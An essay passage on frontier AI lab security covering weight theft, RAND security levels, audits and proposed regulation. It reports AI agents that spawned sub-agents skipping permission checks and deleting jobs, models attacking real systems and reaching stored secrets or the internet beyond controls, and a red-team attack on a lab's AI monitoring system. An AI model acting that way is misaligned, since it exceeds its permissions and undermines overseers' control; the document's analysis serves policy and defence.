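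Even a good auditor depends on the logs. rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's August report. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were missing. The company believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

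In an authorised attack, the company lets specialists try to break in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI. According to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. At Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

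A successful attack is close to proof that a weakness existed. A failed one proves much less, and the cost of a realistic test rises steeply with the attacker it imitates. The prices in the table are RAND's budgets for the attackers themselves. Suppose a $10 million state operation has a one-in-five chance of stealing Heron's weights. The company pays for three full-scale imitations, at a cost of $30 million, and the chance that all three fail is:

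0.8^3 ≈ 51%

The company could easily conclude that it was safe. But RAND thinks the most capable states can run more than 100 operations of this size a year. If one of them made ten independent attempts on Heron, its chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't bribe an engineer or threaten anyone's family. But they can start with an insider's account, which shows what a bribed engineer could do and saves money by skipping the expensive part of the attack.

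### Grading the promises

The non-profit SaferAI has assessed developers about as thoroughly as reading their documents allows. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, a supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the basis for every score.

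Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could do far better by adopting practices already in use. Protection against theft of weights belongs to a category called risk treatment, where the median was 21% and the combined best practices also reached 54%. That category includes safeguards against misuse too, so neither figure measures security alone.

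Stelling and colleagues attribute much of the result to vague wording. Companies promise to do important things "as appropriate", or say they "may consider" them, which leaves outsiders nothing definite to check. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

The grades measure what a company has promised and are weak evidence of how well it is defended. The researchers warn that practice may differ from the documents, and that they scored only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company with excellent defences and a vague framework would score badly. The grades are most useful for deciding which promises an auditor could test.

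### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says the level applies to the companies, not their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

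Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers SL3 well below what a company needs against a state like China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". According to Faisal, Neuberger saw a mismatch between how the laboratories describe the risks and how much they spend on security.

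Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterisation of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. If so, the assessors had only what outsiders can learn from documents, conversations and known incidents. That evidence can't distinguish a company just above SL3 from one just below it, because the difference may be a single old storage system without two-person approval. The second-hand reports also differ on whether the companies reach SL3. A summary above Mehta's article puts both below it, while the article itself and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) say they may be at it.

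Anthropic had already published the answer to the larger question, so the assessors hardly needed access to its systems. Its ASL-3 standard leaves both determined state attackers and insiders with access to the systems that hold the weights out of scope, so the company does not claim to meet every SL3 requirement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically improve". These admissions are believable because they do not help the company commercially.

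The public evidence about OpenAI comes instead from break-ins. Its own models reached hundreds of its stored secrets in July, and Hacktron got in two months later. These break-ins reveal weaknesses, but nobody can infer a security level from them without knowing how close the intruders came to the weights. OpenAI's rating therefore relies more on Rosen and on people the newspaper did not name.

Anthropic's objection is a good reason to treat the rating as imprecise, but not to think the true level is higher. People with internal access, including Anthropic's own staff, have found problems that outsiders could not have known about, such as the eleven months of unfiltered vendor traffic. An assessment with full access might have raised or lowered the rating, and Anthropic could invite one to find out.

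### The argument over Anthropic's cloud providers

Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI. One critic argued publicly that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own security standard. That standard, ASL-3, is supposed to keep model weights highly protected against most attackers, including corporate spies. The critic thought that executives and data centre managers at the cloud companies had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. There might be hundreds of such people, or only tens.

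An Anthropic employee disagreed, saying that the standard does cover people at partner companies with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic is highly protected against them. The employee added that if someone outside the standard's scope stole the weights, Anthropic would still treat it as a security incident. But the employee called this an impression, said the decision belonged to others, and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. The critic remained unconvinced about the partners, and neither side produced evidence that could settle the matter.

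The February report makes the employee's reading harder to defend. It defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights" and doesn't mention permission to use the weights. A cloud technician who services those machines seems to fit this definition. If so, the technician is out of scope, and Anthropic can meet its standard without being able to stop them from stealing the weights, whereas the employee's reading would require defences that work against the technician.

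The same report makes any breach harder to show. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls each security standard required. Anthropic dropped the lists as "overly rigid" and kept the general aims. An outsider can check a list much more easily than a phrase like "highly protected", though the company may well need room to replace an outdated control.

Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing which kinds of staff at each provider can reach the machines, and by having a tester try to take the weights using only the access a data centre technician has. The test would need the provider's consent. A cloud company with many other customers in the same building has reason to refuse, so a government may have to require the test.

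### What governments can demand

The EU AI Office has the widest powers of any authority that has regulated frontier models so far. It already receives signatories' unredacted frameworks, and it can fine a company that gives misleading answers to its questions. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets it evaluate a model, through an ordinary interface or with deeper technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to help. But these evaluations show what a model can do. To learn whether someone could steal it, the office would have to ask for access logs, network settings and test results, and have staff who could spot what was missing from the reply.

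Illinois's annual independent audits begin in 2028. The law sets no minimum level of security, so an honest auditor could pass a company that promises little and keeps those promises. But an auditor who compares Heron's storage logs with its approvals would find the forgotten tool, which nobody could find by reading the company's website.

No US agency has a general power to inspect how a developer protects its weights. The NSA and CAISI test models with the developers' agreement, and members of Congress can ask questions. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the models that had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic said the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Casar had asked for evidence other than the models' transcripts and was unhappy with the reply. As a single member, he could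 not issue a subpoena, although a congressional committee could have.

A company also can't disclose in reply to a letter what it hasn't found. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and in August found an incident from January. The incidents therefore probably began before the April date in Casar's letter. Few regulators could afford a search on that scale, so even a regulator with strong powers would depend on the developer's own tools.

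### Proposals for binding rules

Both companies have asked for some regulation. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that US law require large developers to run a security programme covering the weights, the training systems, partners' access and internal development. Developers would have to test their defences against outsiders and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and their progress in fixing them. The agency could ask for detailed documents. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. Developers would have to report a theft of weights within 15 days even if it had hurt nobody, which would close the largest gap in the state laws.

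The proposal is much less definite about how strong the protection should be. Security would have to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but the proposal doesn't name an attacker or a security level. Yet Anthropic's own policy recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models reach certain abilities. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommended protection extends to threats from insiders, including the chief executive. A law that also bound Anthropic's rivals would remove the company's reason for not promising this alone, so it is odd that its proposed law omits the recommendation.

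OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, whether or not the model deceived anyone. But a notice comes after the controls have failed, and requiring one doesn't strengthen them. The Next Web reports that researchers later said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

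Independent experts tend to ask for stronger defences and more help from the state. Rosen wants developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. She also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist advice, since no company can defend itself well against methods it doesn't know about. The SL5 Task Force's draft is more detailed and even covers windows, but it is a design for companies to adopt and has no legal force.

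All these defences would slow research. That is a serious objection to imposing them on one company, but a weaker one to a common rule, because the competitors it covers would slow down together. Chinese developers would not slow down, so whether the rule is worthwhile depends partly on how much of the American lead they would gain from a theft if the defences were not in place. A legislator could limit the slowdown by requiring SL4 only for models well ahead of any that people can download.

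The need for secrecy makes outside audits harder but does not rule them out. An auditor's notes on Heron would show attackers how to steal from it, and outside access has already caused problems. In one case, a misconfigured test environment at another organisation let Claude models reach the internet. Anthropic's proposal would therefore require evaluators to secure any access they receive. Auditors can also read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices and take nothing away.

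The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The number of people needed is not large. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to pass its reporting thresholds. If each annual audit took five specialists three months, the total would be:

15 × 5 × 3 = 225 months of work ≈ 19 full-time auditors

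But these 19 people would need to understand both AI clusters and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and each developer that aims for SL4 wants a security team of about 100 people with much the same skills. Auditors who hope to work for a developer later, or who depend on its fees, have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, making them wait before taking a job with a developer, and having the government rate them and assign the best at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

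The six companies that signed the White House accord can't wait for such a system. Their deadline for hiring auditors comes before the deadline for control standards, so they have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check.
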